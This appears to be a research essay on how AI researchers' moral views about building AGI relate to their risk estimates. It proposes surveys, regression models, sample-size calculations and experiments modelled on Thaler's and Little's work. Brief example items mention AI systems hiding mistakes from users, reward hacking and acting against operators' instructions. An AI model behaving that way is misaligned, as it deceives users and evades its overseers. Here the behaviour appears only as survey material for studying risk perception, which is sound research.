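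So having more to gain seems to have changed a factual belief, though the belief was about a stranger's honesty, not the danger of a technology. An AI developer could use a low risk estimate in a similar way. If Daniel believes AGI is safe, he can keep his salary without wondering whether he is endangering anyone.

In *On self-serving strategic beliefs*, Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020) found that players with a motive to think badly of others were no more cynical than neutral observers. But across the data they examined, including Di Tella's, people with a stronger motive thought worse of others than people with a weaker one.

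Those results can both be true. Suppose neutral observers think that 60% of recipients took the side payment, dictators with a lot to gain also think 60% did, and dictators with little to gain think 45% did. Having more to gain has raised the dictators' estimate by 15 percentage points, but those with a lot to gain agree with the observers, while the others are unusually trusting. Similarly, if self-interest explained the whole gap between Ruth's estimate and Daniel's, either estimate might still match a neutral expert's. Such an expert would also be hard to find, since most people who know a lot about AI work on it.

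### Who gains from which estimate?

Developers gain from low risk estimates because they can enjoy their work, their shares may be worth more if governments don't restrict AI, and other people will admire them for building something useful. A founder might sometimes gain from a high estimate instead, because a technology powerful enough to end the world may impress investors.

Safety researchers and campaigners gain from high estimates. Donors are more likely to fund work on a danger they believe in, and people who have warned about AI have a reputation to protect. For technical safety researchers, money is probably a weaker motive than status, because many of them could find well-paid work building AI if the danger turned out to be small. Campaigners may have fewer alternatives.

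People who argue about this online have made the good point that a desire to protect one's job could explain any risk estimate, high or low, so we learn very little from it about why a particular person holds theirs. Anyone who thinks the risk is low can say that safety researchers exaggerate it to protect their jobs, while anyone who thinks it is high can say that developers play it down for the same reason. The same argument can be made about nuclear war or climate change.

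Selection has the same problem. Perhaps safety researchers give high estimates because only worried people take up the work. But forecasters who became worried may also have left to work on AI safety, leaving a calmer group behind. Comparing the two groups wouldn't show which one is closer to the truth.

The objection is right about snapshot data. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, and industry toxicologists saw less danger in chemicals than university toxicologists did. Selection, interest and self-justification could each explain both results, and so could better information. But they make different predictions about when people's estimates change:

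| | Before taking the job | While doing it | After leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Estimates already differ | No change | No change |
| **Interest** | No difference | Estimates move towards what the job rewards | Estimates move back |
| **Self-justification** | No difference | Estimates move towards what makes the job seem right | The change mostly lasts |
| **Learning on the job** | No difference | Estimates move towards what the evidence supports | The change lasts |

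If selection is at work, some researchers will change their risk estimates and then change jobs as a result, whereas self-interest and self-justification would shift their estimates after they take a new job. A study that followed researchers as they changed jobs could check which change came first.

The predicted effects of interest and self-justification differ most for people who made a sacrifice. Suppose Ruth turned down a job at Daniel's company that paid five times as much. She has little financial reason to believe that AGI is dangerous, since she could earn more by deciding that it isn't. But if it isn't dangerous, she gave up the money for nothing, so self-justification would push her risk estimate up. If Daniel sold his shares, his estimate should rise if interest had been keeping it low, but change little if self-justification had, because he would still have helped to build AGI.

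Learning on the job is harder to separate from the other explanations. Someone who joins an AI company sees systems that outsiders don't, and may become less worried for good reasons. Comparing how views change among the company's safety staff and product staff, who can see the same systems, could offer a clue. If product staff become less worried while safety staff become more worried, self-interest or self-justification becomes more likely. However, people who start with different assumptions can sometimes diverge after seeing the same evidence, without any bias.

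### What researchers say about their own reasons

A few prominent researchers have said publicly why they left a company. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He had recently come to think that AI might overtake people much sooner than he had expected. By his account, his factual belief changed before he left, which fits self-selection.

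Hinton also told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. That justification doesn't depend on the work being safe. People can excuse what they have done without lowering their risk estimates, so self-justification needn't make their moral views match their risk estimates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it wouldn't take such shares away.) If he had acted only on financial interest, he would have signed. But because he was willing to give up so much, he might find it harder to decide later that the danger was small.

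Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned the same year and said that safety had taken second place to products. He soon joined Anthropic, which builds similar systems. He seems to have objected to how OpenAI was building AI rather than to building it at all.

These accounts may be sincere but incomplete, because people explain a decision after they have made it, when they have the most reason to justify it. They also come from people who left and wanted to talk about it. People who privately decide that the risk is acceptable and stay in their jobs seldom publish their reasons.

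## How could a survey measure the fit among AI researchers?

A survey could ask AI researchers whether building AGI is wrong in itself, ask separately how likely particular harms are, and check whether the answers are correlated. Unlike existing surveys, it would have to distinguish people like Ruth, who objects to AGI in principle, from people like Omar, who would gladly build it if it were safe.

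### Asking about right and wrong

The hard part is getting people to set the consequences aside. Liu and Ditto asked whether a practice would be wrong even if it achieved its aims, which left people free to imagine side effects. An item about AGI should rule out the harms too. It should also rule out the gamble, because some people think it is wrong to risk other people's lives even when the risk pays off. One version would be:

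> Suppose everyone had known for certain, before anybody started, that AGI would be safe. It would harm no one, people would stay in control of it, and everybody would share in its benefits. How right or wrong would it be to build it?

Respondents could answer on a scale from −3 (very wrong) to +3 (very admirable). Ruth should choose a negative number, and Omar should choose zero or a positive number. The organisers could then ask respondents whether AGI might have gone badly in the situation they just considered. Anyone who says yes has probably answered a different question from the one intended, and the organisers could check whether the fit disappears when they exclude those people.

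"It would harm no one" is ambiguous, because Ruth may think that AGI could be a victim. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* when they asked experts to rate the risk to AI systems' welfare. Their severity scale didn't cover harm to AIs, so they told experts to adapt the part about human rights, which the experts found difficult. A survey about AGI could add a second version of the item in which the machine has no feelings. If Ruth no longer objects, her objection was about the machine's welfare.

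The survey also needs an item to measure Daniel's enthusiasm, such as whether creating AGI would still be a fine achievement if it brought no practical benefits and did no harm. Without one, Daniel might look the same as someone who merely sees nothing wrong with AGI.

To measure the all-things-considered judgment, the survey could ask, "Taking into account everything you expect to happen, is it right or wrong for companies to try to build AGI now?" It could also reuse Field's question about when we should build AGI, with the fastest option reworded to be about AGI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) shows that the other three options are about AGI, but the fastest is about developing "more powerful and more general systems". Someone could want those systems as fast as possible without wanting AGI.

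If researchers' risk estimates correlate strongly with their all-things-considered judgments but hardly at all with their inherent ones, the researchers are probably letting the risk affect their verdict, as they should.

### Asking about harms and benefits

A factual question should specify an outcome and a deadline. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, in which experts answered in several rounds and saw each other's answers in between, is a partial model. For each of 24 risks, the 272 experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as they were.

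They also answered for a scenario with some practical safety measures. This is useful because Ruth and Daniel could agree about the technology and disagree only about whether governments will regulate it.

A survey of the fit should ask about deaths and money separately. Losing $100 billion is much more likely than losing a million lives, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. If people who disapprove of AGI think first of money and others think first of deaths, that alone would create a correlation between moral views and risk estimates. The survey should also collect each person's answers before showing them anyone else's, since people may shift their answers towards their colleagues'.

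These items could work:

| | What is the probability that... |
|---|---|
| **Harm** | by the end of 2031, AI systems acting against their operators' instructions will have killed more than 1,000 people? |
| **Harm** | by the end of 2031, a cyberattack run mainly by AI will have cost more than $100 billion? |
| **Benefit** | by the end of 2036, a drug designed mainly by AI will have halved deaths from a common cancer in some country? |
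| **Benefit** | by the end of 2036, AI will have helped to halve the price of electricity in at least ten countries? |
| **AGI** | by the end of 2040, somebody will have built AGI? |
| **Catastrophe** | if somebody builds AGI by then, it will cause human extinction by 2100? |

The benefit items would help to separate moral coherence from a general expectation that AI will change a lot.

The earlier dates also let the organisers eventually check the answers. If respondents who overestimated the harms mostly disapproved of AGI, and those who underestimated them mostly approved, that would be better evidence of bias than the correlation alone. The survey would need many items, though, because most of these harms are unlikely and low estimates will usually look accurate whether or not they were sensible.

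Respondents also need a way to give very small probabilities. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and others in which people estimated the chance of extinction to be almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and being able to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts notes that researchers seem to have observed this only once. Even so, an answer box that suggests whole percentages may not suit someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000.

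The survey should ask a random half of respondents the probability questions before the moral ones, because moral questions can influence the factual answers that follow them. The fit in this half is the most trustworthy.

### What the AI Impacts dispute teaches

AI researchers have already argued about how to ask such questions. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that the survey focused on how much to worry instead of on careful risk analysis. He also objected to questions that asked people to assume somebody would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine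 learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause human extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. In their view, it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. She thinks they are still worth having, because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and because governments have to act on somebody's guess. She also varies the wording to see how much it matters. In 2023, each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question at random. The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about people being unable to control advanced AI.

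The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI and 10% for extinction from losing control of AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Perhaps naming a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, makes a disaster easier to imagine. Or perhaps the medians differ so much only because 5% and 10% are popular round numbers. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

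The newest survey wave, conducted in December 2024 and reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the same problem. According to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, double the 2023 figure. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, so opinion may have changed less than the median suggests.

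Wording made an even bigger difference to forecasts of progress. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date they gave for a 50% chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* was 2098. Grace and her colleagues aren't sure why the two dates are so far apart.

O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey isn't neutral either. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which invites people to name a worry, and only 1.4% of the answers were that nothing worried them.

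A slanted question may distort the measured fit between moral views and risk estimates less than it distorts the average estimate reported in headlines. If the word "extinction" adds five points to everyone's estimate, the average rises by five points and the correlation with moral views stays the same. The correlation changes only if the word affects some people more than others, for instance by alarming mainly those who already dislike AGI. The organisers can check this by giving different wordings to random groups and comparing the fit in each.

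A survey can address Dietterich's complaint simply by asking how likely AGI is before asking what it would do. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of existing by 2040, and a 30% chance of causing extinction if it does, puts the combined risk at 3%. Someone who answers 90% and 3.3% arrives at about the same figure. A single question about the combined risk would hide their disagreement on both probabilities.

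### Who answers

Surveys can also go wrong because of who doesn't answer them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't answer her invitation from AI Impacts, and suspects that the people who do tend to be junior or keen to have their say. Self-selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median answer to an extinction question before the event was between 40% and 60%. The median in the survey of researchers was 5%, although the wording and the date also differed slightly.

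AI Impacts has good evidence that its median risk estimate of 5% didn't come from activists rushing to take part. Its 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

This defence doesn't work for a correlation. Suppose there are 4,000 researchers, with 1,000 in each of the four combinations of moral view and risk belief, so that the true correlation is zero. Those who think AGI is wrong and dangerous, or right and safe, have views that are easy to explain, and 12% of them respond. Those with mixed views find the questions awkward, and only 6% respond. The survey then gets 120 answers from each of the first two combinations and 60 from each of the others. Half of the respondents think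 AGI is dangerous, the same share as among all 4,000, but the correlation between thinking it wrong and thinking it dangerous is 0.33.

A vague invitation would help here too, since people can't avoid awkward questions they don't know about. Paying people would also help. AI Impacts pays respondents $50 and suggests offering a few people much more to see whether the extra respondents answer differently. If researchers who respond only for $300 show the same fit as the rest, reluctance to respond probably isn't creating the fit.

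Who is invited also matters. AI Impacts invites authors from six leading conferences and journals. As Mitchell points out, these don't include the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors have probably thought hardest about right and wrong. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less than they used to. A survey of moral views would need to seek out both groups.

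### Asking about expertise

The survey has to measure feeling like an expert separately from being one.

Brauner and colleagues measured self-perceived expertise on five levels, from "no expertise" to "recognized authority in the field of AI". It would be better to ask separately about expertise in building AI systems, AI safety research, forecasting, and how governments and companies behave, since the chance of catastrophe depends on all four. A skilled engineer may rate herself highly on building AI systems but low on understanding governments and companies.

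A short quiz could measure actual knowledge. It should cover both sides' specialities, because a quiz about safety research alone would mostly identify people who worry about safety. One question could ask for the term for when a model earns more and more reward without doing what its designers wanted (reward hacking). Another could ask why engineers store a model's numbers with fewer bits (to save memory). The quiz would need a time limit of perhaps 20 seconds per question to stop respondents from asking a chatbot.

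The survey could detect overclaiming the way the experiments on made-up financial terms did. Respondents would say which of 18 technical terms they know, 12 of them real and six invented, such as "Lindqvist regularization" or "gradient tethering". Suppose Ruth claims to know nine of the real terms (75%) and none of the invented ones, while Daniel claims 11 of the real ones (92%) and three of the invented ones (50%). Subtracting the second percentage from the first gives Ruth a score of 75 and Daniel a score of 42. The organisers would have to search for the invented terms just before the survey starts, because AI researchers coin new terms all the time.

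### The model

The organisers could then estimate this equation:

risk = a + b1(moral) + b2(expertise) + b3(moral × expertise) + controls

Here *risk* is a person's probability of some harm, *moral* is how wrong they think building AGI is in itself, and *expertise* is how expert they feel. The last two are measured in standard deviations from the average, so an average person scores zero on both. b1 is the fit for someone with average expertise, and b2 is the difference expertise makes to the risk estimate of someone with average moral views. b3 is how much the fit changes with each standard deviation of expertise.

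Suppose b1 is 4 percentage points and b3 is 2. Among people who feel averagely expert, those who find AGI one standard deviation more wrong put the risk 4 points higher. Among people one standard deviation above average in expertise, the difference is 4 + 2 = 6 points, and among those one below, it is 4 − 2 = 2 points. If b1 is positive, the possible results for b3 mean:

| b3 | Meaning |
|---|---|
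| **Positive** | The fit is tighter among people who feel more expert, as in Liu and Ditto's survey. |
| **About zero** | Feeling expert makes little difference, or the survey was too small to detect one. |
| **Negative** | The fit is looser among people who feel more expert. |

Adding the quiz score and its interaction with moral views would show whether knowledge and confidence affect the fit differently. If b3 were positive for self-perceived expertise and negative for the quiz score, that would suggest that confidence strengthens the fit and knowledge weakens it.

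The size and even the sign of b3 can depend on the units used for risk. For example, people who feel inexpert might put the risk at 1% if they approve of AGI and 2% if they don't, while people who feel expert might say 10% and 20%. In percentage points, disapproval raises the estimate by 1 in the first group and 10 in the second, so b3 is clearly positive. But the odds roughly double in both groups, so in log odds b3 is close to zero. Log odds are probably the better choice, because evidence multiplies the odds. The organisers should announce their choice of units before they see the data.

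The analysis could control for age, gender, country, research field, politics, and ratings of other hazards such as nuclear power, which would measure a general tendency to see danger. It should also control for moral conviction and its interaction with moral views, since people with strong convictions often consider themselves experts too.

The analysis should not control for the all-things-considered judgment, because that judgment probably depends on both inherent morality and risk, and holding it constant would distort the relation between them. For example, among researchers who say we should build AGI "eventually, but not soon", some think it is wrong in itself. If they also saw a high risk, most of them would have said "never", so they will tend to give low risk estimates. Within this group, believing that AGI is wrong in itself will therefore seem to go with believing that it is safe.

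### How many people it would take

Suppose the organisers divide respondents into those who feel more expert and those who feel less expert, and the true correlations between moral views and risk estimates are 0.5 and 0.3. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Fisher's conversion turns the two correlations into 0.549 and 0.310, a difference of 0.240. The number of people needed in each group is

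2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.240)² + 3 ≈ 276

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. That is 552 people altogether. At a response rate of 8%, similar to Bao's, it would take about 6,900 invitations.

A smaller difference would be much harder to find:

| Correlations in the two groups | People needed in each group | Invitations at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| **0.30 and 0.50** | 276 | 6,900 |
| **0.21 and 0.35** | 680 | 17,000 |
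| **0.30 and 0.40** | 1,208 | 30,200 |

The middle row differs from the first only in having noisier answers, with a reliability of 0.7 for both measures. Asking several questions about each topic and averaging the answers could therefore reduce the number of invitations needed by about 10,000. The survey in the last row isn't feasible at an 8% response rate, because AI Impacts could find only about 20,000 addresses for its six venues. At the 15% response rate that AI Impacts achieved in 2023, about 16,100 invitations would be enough.

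Splitting people into two groups loses information because it treats someone just above the middle the same as a world authority. The equation uses everyone's exact score, so it should need somewhat fewer people, but the calculation gives a reasonable target for the sample size.

### A cheap first step

Before recruiting anyone for a new survey, researchers could look at the data that Brauner and colleagues have already published. Of their 119 experts, 11 said they had basic knowledge, 51 described themselves as well-informed, 48 as experts and nine as recognised authorities. Combining the lower two levels and the upper two gives groups of 62 and 57.

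The survey had no moral question, so the rating of whether each scenario would be positive or negative would have to stand in for one. It asked about the risk to society as well as to the respondent personally. Brauner and colleagues left the answers about society out of their analysis because they were so similar to those about personal risk, but the published data includes them, and they suit a question about catastrophe better.

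The reanalysis could go like this:

1. From each rating, subtract the experts' average rating for that scenario, so that nobody looks worried merely because they drew frightening scenarios.
2. Average each person's adjusted ratings, and correlate risk with value in each of the two groups.
3. Fit the equation with self-rated expertise, and again with years of experience or number of publications in its place.

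Publication records are harder to exaggerate than self-ratings, though they don't test knowledge. If the fit is tighter among people who call themselves experts but not among people who have published a lot, feeling like an expert may strengthen the fit.

With so few people, the comparison would have only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.3 and 0.5. For an 80% chance, the larger correlation would have to be about 0.68. Finding no difference would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists, and a statistically significant difference would probably be exaggerated. The data would be more reliably useful for planning a proper survey. Each expert rated 15 scenarios, so an analyst could compare two halves of each person's answers to estimate how noisy they are, then work out how many people the survey would need.

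AI Impacts may also have useful data. In its newest survey, 34% of researchers said that faster global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose slower progress, and 29% chose the current speed. Nearly everyone who takes these surveys also answers a question about extinction. Correlating the two answers would take almost no work, but a preference about speed is something like an all-things-considered judgment.

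### What even a perfect survey couldn't show

Even if every AI researcher in the world answered honestly and without noise, and those who think AGI is wrong in itself gave much higher risk estimates, the survey wouldn't show which belief came first. The organisers chose to put *risk* on the left of the equation and *moral* on the right, but the correlation would be the same if they swapped the two. Asking about a perfectly safe AGI wouldn't settle the order either. A researcher who came to loathe the project because she thought it was deadly may now sincerely believe that she would loathe it even if it were safe.

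The sign of b3 has the same problem. A tighter fit among people who feel expert could equally mean that they bend the facts to suit their morals or that they have spent longer working out what the facts imply and have adjusted their moral views more thoroughly.

The survey also could not show whose estimates are wrong. If every researcher's estimate were ten points too high, the correlation would be the same as if they were all correct. The organisers could ask people which belief came first, but Ruth would have to answer from memory, and she would probably prefer to remember starting with the evidence.

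## What experiment would show that moral views drive risk estimates?

Testing whether moral views affect risk estimates requires changing AI researchers' moral views and measuring whether their estimates change too. The most direct way is to repeat Liu and Ditto's death penalty experiment with essays about AGI. Other options are to look for signs of motive without persuading anyone, pay people for accurate forecasts, or follow researchers for years as they change jobs.

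### Essays about right and wrong

The experimenters would first ask AI researchers for their moral views and risk estimates. A few weeks later, they would randomly assign each researcher one of three essays. One would argue that building AGI is wrong in itself, another would argue that it is right in itself, and the third, a control, would cover an unrelated topic such as the history of maps. Everyone would then estimate the probabilities of the same harms and benefits again. If moral coherence affects risk estimates, readers of the "wrong" essay should expect more harm and less benefit than readers of the "right" essay. Comparing each of these groups with the control group would show whether one essay or both had an effect.

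These essays would be harder to write than the ones about the death penalty, because a moral argument about AGI can also imply that it is dangerous. "Nobody may gamble with other people's lives" implies that AGI is a gamble. "It is wrong to make a mind in order to own it" suggests that the mind would have wishes of its own, which might make it seem harder to control. A better argument would be that no company has the right to make so large a decision for everyone else, however well it turns out. The organisers could show drafts to other researchers and cut any sentence that seems to imply how dangerous AGI is.

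The experimenters should also measure moral views again at the end, to check that the essays changed them. Suppose the "wrong" essay leads readers to rate AGI half a point more wrong than the "right" essay does, and to put the risk of some harm 1 percentage point higher. Each point of disapproval then adds 2 percentage points to the risk estimate. If a survey finds that researchers who disapprove by one point more put the risk 4 percentage points higher, moral views might account for about half of that association. This calculation assumes that the essays affect risk estimates only through moral views, and that a view formed minutes earlier has the same effect as one held for years, which is doubtful.

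The experiment could also test whether risk estimates drive moral views. Two more groups would read real test results with no moral argument, one group seeing results that make AGI look dangerous and the other seeing results that make it look safe. Both groups would then say how wrong it would be to build an AGI that everybody knew to be harmless. If their answers differ, factual beliefs can change even people's views of how wrong building AGI is in itself.

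The main weakness, as with the death penalty essays, is that readers might be responding to a general bad feeling about AGI, treating a good moral argument as evidence about the risks, or guessing what the organisers want to hear.

An idea from Little and Nunnari would help with the last two problems. If people follow Bayes' rule, the order in which they receive information shouldn't affect their final beliefs. In the experiment where people argued for or against a ballot proposal, some learned their side before reading about the proposal and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. Among those who learned it first, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone had the same kinds of information and the same task by the end, so learning their side early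 seems to have changed how they took in the facts.

In the AGI version, half of the readers would see the moral essay before a mixed set of technical findings, and half would see it after them. The essay should have more effect when it comes first if it changes how people read the findings, but its position should make little difference if it works only as evidence or as a hint about the desired answer. Order can also matter because people tend to remember best what they read first or last. The organisers could measure that effect by varying the position of the control text too.

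The effect may be weak, since Little and Nunnari found an order effect only when people had to argue for a side. The organisers could strengthen the treatment by asking each participant to write a paragraph defending the essay's position, although some would probably start writing about consequences.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, each group needs

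2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392 people

where 2.8 is the sum of the same 1.96 and 0.84 as in the survey calculation. The answers from a few weeks earlier would reduce this a great deal. If they correlate with the later answers at 0.8, they account for 64% of the variation between people, and the organisers need only 36% as many, or about 141 per group. Five groups (three for the essays, two for the mirror arm) then come to about 700 people instead of 1,960.

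### Two earlier attempts

A survey of AI scientists has already included an experiment, though not one about morality or risk. Bao randomly gave about 2,100 scientists one of three short editorials or none. One, supposedly from *Nature Machine Intelligence*, was titled "We should collaborate with social scientists". Another, supposedly from *Nature Human Behaviour*, was titled "AI scientists should collaborate with us". The third was about gene-edited crops.

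The editorials had no detectable effect on how likely the scientists were to use social science in their own work. Those who read the outsiders' version thought *other* AI scientists were less likely to use it, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, compared with people who read nothing. Bao suggests that two short paragraphs may be too little to change a settled habit. About a third of the scientists in each group failed to identify which journal their editorial came from. So enough AI scientists will take part in a randomised experiment, but an essay about AGI would have to be longer, and the organisers would have to check that people had read it.

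*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found a bigger change but can't show what caused it. In March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with Soares, after which the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

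There was no control group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers anyway. Some may have given a higher number to be polite about the talk, even though the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the study, acknowledge this possibility. The event was also largely about facts, so it is closer to the mirror arm than to the moral essays.

The results still help with planning. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and the other eight didn't change theirs. If an hour of argument about the danger raises well-informed people's estimates by only 3 points, an essay that never mentions the danger will probably change AI researchers' estimates by less.

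### Messages from an unknown source

A design from the economist Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* can detect motives without changing anyone's moral view. It uses questions with known numerical answers. For AI researchers, one question might be, "In a set of unpublished safety tests, in what percentage of runs did the AI system hide a mistake from its user?"

Each person first gives their median estimate, the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose Ruth says 40% and Daniel says 10%. The computer then randomly picks one of two sources, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies. Participants know this but don't know which source they have. The source tells Ruth that the true figure is higher than 40%, and she says how likely it is that the source is honest.

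She should say 50%. An honest source sends this message if the truth is above 40%, and a dishonest source sends it if the truth is below 40%. By her own account, each of these has a probability of one half. Both sources are equally likely to send the message, so it gives her no evidence about which one she has. The same is true if the message says "lower", and for Daniel at 10%, however much he and Ruth disagree.

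The design works only if each person gets a message about their own median. Suppose the source had instead told both Ruth and Daniel that the figure was above 25%. Ruth might already have been 80% sure of that, and should therefore put the chance that the source is honest at 80%. Daniel might have been only 20% sure, and should answer 20%. They would look biased, but both would be reasoning correctly from their existing beliefs. Using their own medians removes that explanation, so if Ruth trusts "higher" more than "lower", it is probably because she wants the answer to be higher.

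If moral views drive risk estimates, researchers who think AGI is wrong will trust messages that point to more danger, and those who think it is right will trust messages that point to less. Thaler found a similar pattern in American politics. In 2018, people rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be honest than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was in between. A replication a year later gave the same results.

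The method is also precise. With 897 people answering up to nine political questions each, the standard error of the gap was 0.6 points. With 100 AI researchers and equally noisy answers, the standard error would be about 0.6 × √(897/100) = 1.8 points, so a gap of 9 points would still be five standard errors from zero.

People could produce a gap without motivated reasoning if they misreport their medians. If Ruth really thinks the figure is 40% but says 30% to avoid sounding alarmist, she has good reason to trust a message that the figure is higher than 30%. Thaler considered this and thought it unlikely to explain the political results. Misreporting seems more likely among AI researchers, some of whom worry about their reputations. Paying people for accurate medians, as Thaler did, should reduce it.

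A gap also wouldn't show which motive was responsible. Ruth might want the figure to be high because she thinks AGI is wrong, because she has warned about it in public, or because her friends expect it to be high. A desire for good news looks like a weak motive, though. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) used the same method with good and bad news, such as how many children survive a form of leukaemia. In experiments with over 1,500 people, participants trusted good news no more than bad news (a difference of −0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.7). They did trust messages more when these suited their politics (by 5.3 points) or flattered their own performance (by 8.5 points). So if Daniel trusts reassuring messages about AI, it's probably not just because he wants everyone to survive.

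To find out whether morality is the motive, the organisers would have to vary it. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree a test can succeed only if the experimenters manipulate the motive itself, and that previous studies have not done this cleanly. The organisers could do it by giving each person one of the moral essays at random and then seeing whose messages they trust.

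### A bias that no new evidence reveals

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, argues that watching how people respond to evidence can't show whether their wishes distort their beliefs. In Little's model, for every person whose wishes do, there could be an unbiased person with different initial beliefs who would believe exactly the same things after seeing any evidence.

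Suppose the evidence Ruth has seen supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1:9, but her dislike of AGI triples the odds to 3:9, or 25%. Omar also starts at 25%, but without this bias. Both then see a result that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, so their odds double to 6:9, or 40%. They will keep agreeing whatever they see next. Ruth's updates can be reasonable even if her starting estimate was biased, so comparing them with Omar's can't show whether it was.

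Thaler's design solves part of this problem because it establishes how an unbiased person should answer. But it detects a motive only if that motive affects how someone judges the new message. If Ruth's dislike raised her estimates years ago and has had no effect since, the median she reports already reflects it. She will then trust both messages equally and pass the test, even though her median is too high.

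Thaler also found that people trusted false messages on political topics 6 points more than true ones. A false message always points away from the truth, so someone who guessed too high is told the answer is even higher. People seem to have preferred messages that would make their mistakes worse, as we would expect if the same motive had helped cause those mistakes. This didn't happen on neutral topics. The organisers could look for the same pattern among AI researchers who overestimate or underestimate how often systems misbehave.

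Little and Nunnari also point out that the method is unrealistic, because most information doesn't come from a source with a known chance of lying and doesn't tell people which side of their own guess the truth is on. The method also needs questions with known answers, so researchers can't apply it to the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe.

### Paying for accuracy

Some people may give a high or low estimate to show which side they are on, without believing it. They would expect to earn less by doing this if they were paid for accuracy. The organisers would ask everyone moral questions, wait a few weeks, and then ask how likely certain events are to happen within a year. For example, one event could be a government agency reporting a death caused by an AI system acting against its operator's instructions. A random half of the participants would get a flat fee, and the other half would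 be paid according to their accuracy.

The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Ruth says 40%, she scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the event happens and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it doesn't.

Suppose she believes the probability is 20%. If she says 40%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.20. If she says 20%, it is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Lower scores are better, and no other answer has a lower expected score, so she does best by saying what she believes. Thaler used an equivalent rule to reward people for their ratings of the sources, but turned the points into a chance of winning a $10 bonus so that people who dislike risk would have no reason to misreport their beliefs.

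If part of the match between researchers' moral views and their risk estimates is insincere, it should be weaker among people paid for accuracy. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* reviews two explanations for why Democrats and Republicans answer factual questions differently. They may answer insincerely, or they may not know the answer and work out one that suits their side, which is called congenial inference. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, Matthew Graham re-examined 44 studies and found that insincere answers account for about a quarter of the bias.

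If the same were true of AI researchers, paying them might reduce a correlation of 0.4 to 0.3. Detecting that difference would take 1,208 people in each half, by the same calculation as for the survey. The payments may also be too small to change people's answers. If a perfect forecast earns $100 and the payment falls by $1 for every 0.01 on the Brier score, Ruth loses only $4 on average by saying 40% when she believes 20%, and she may think that warning people is worth more than that.

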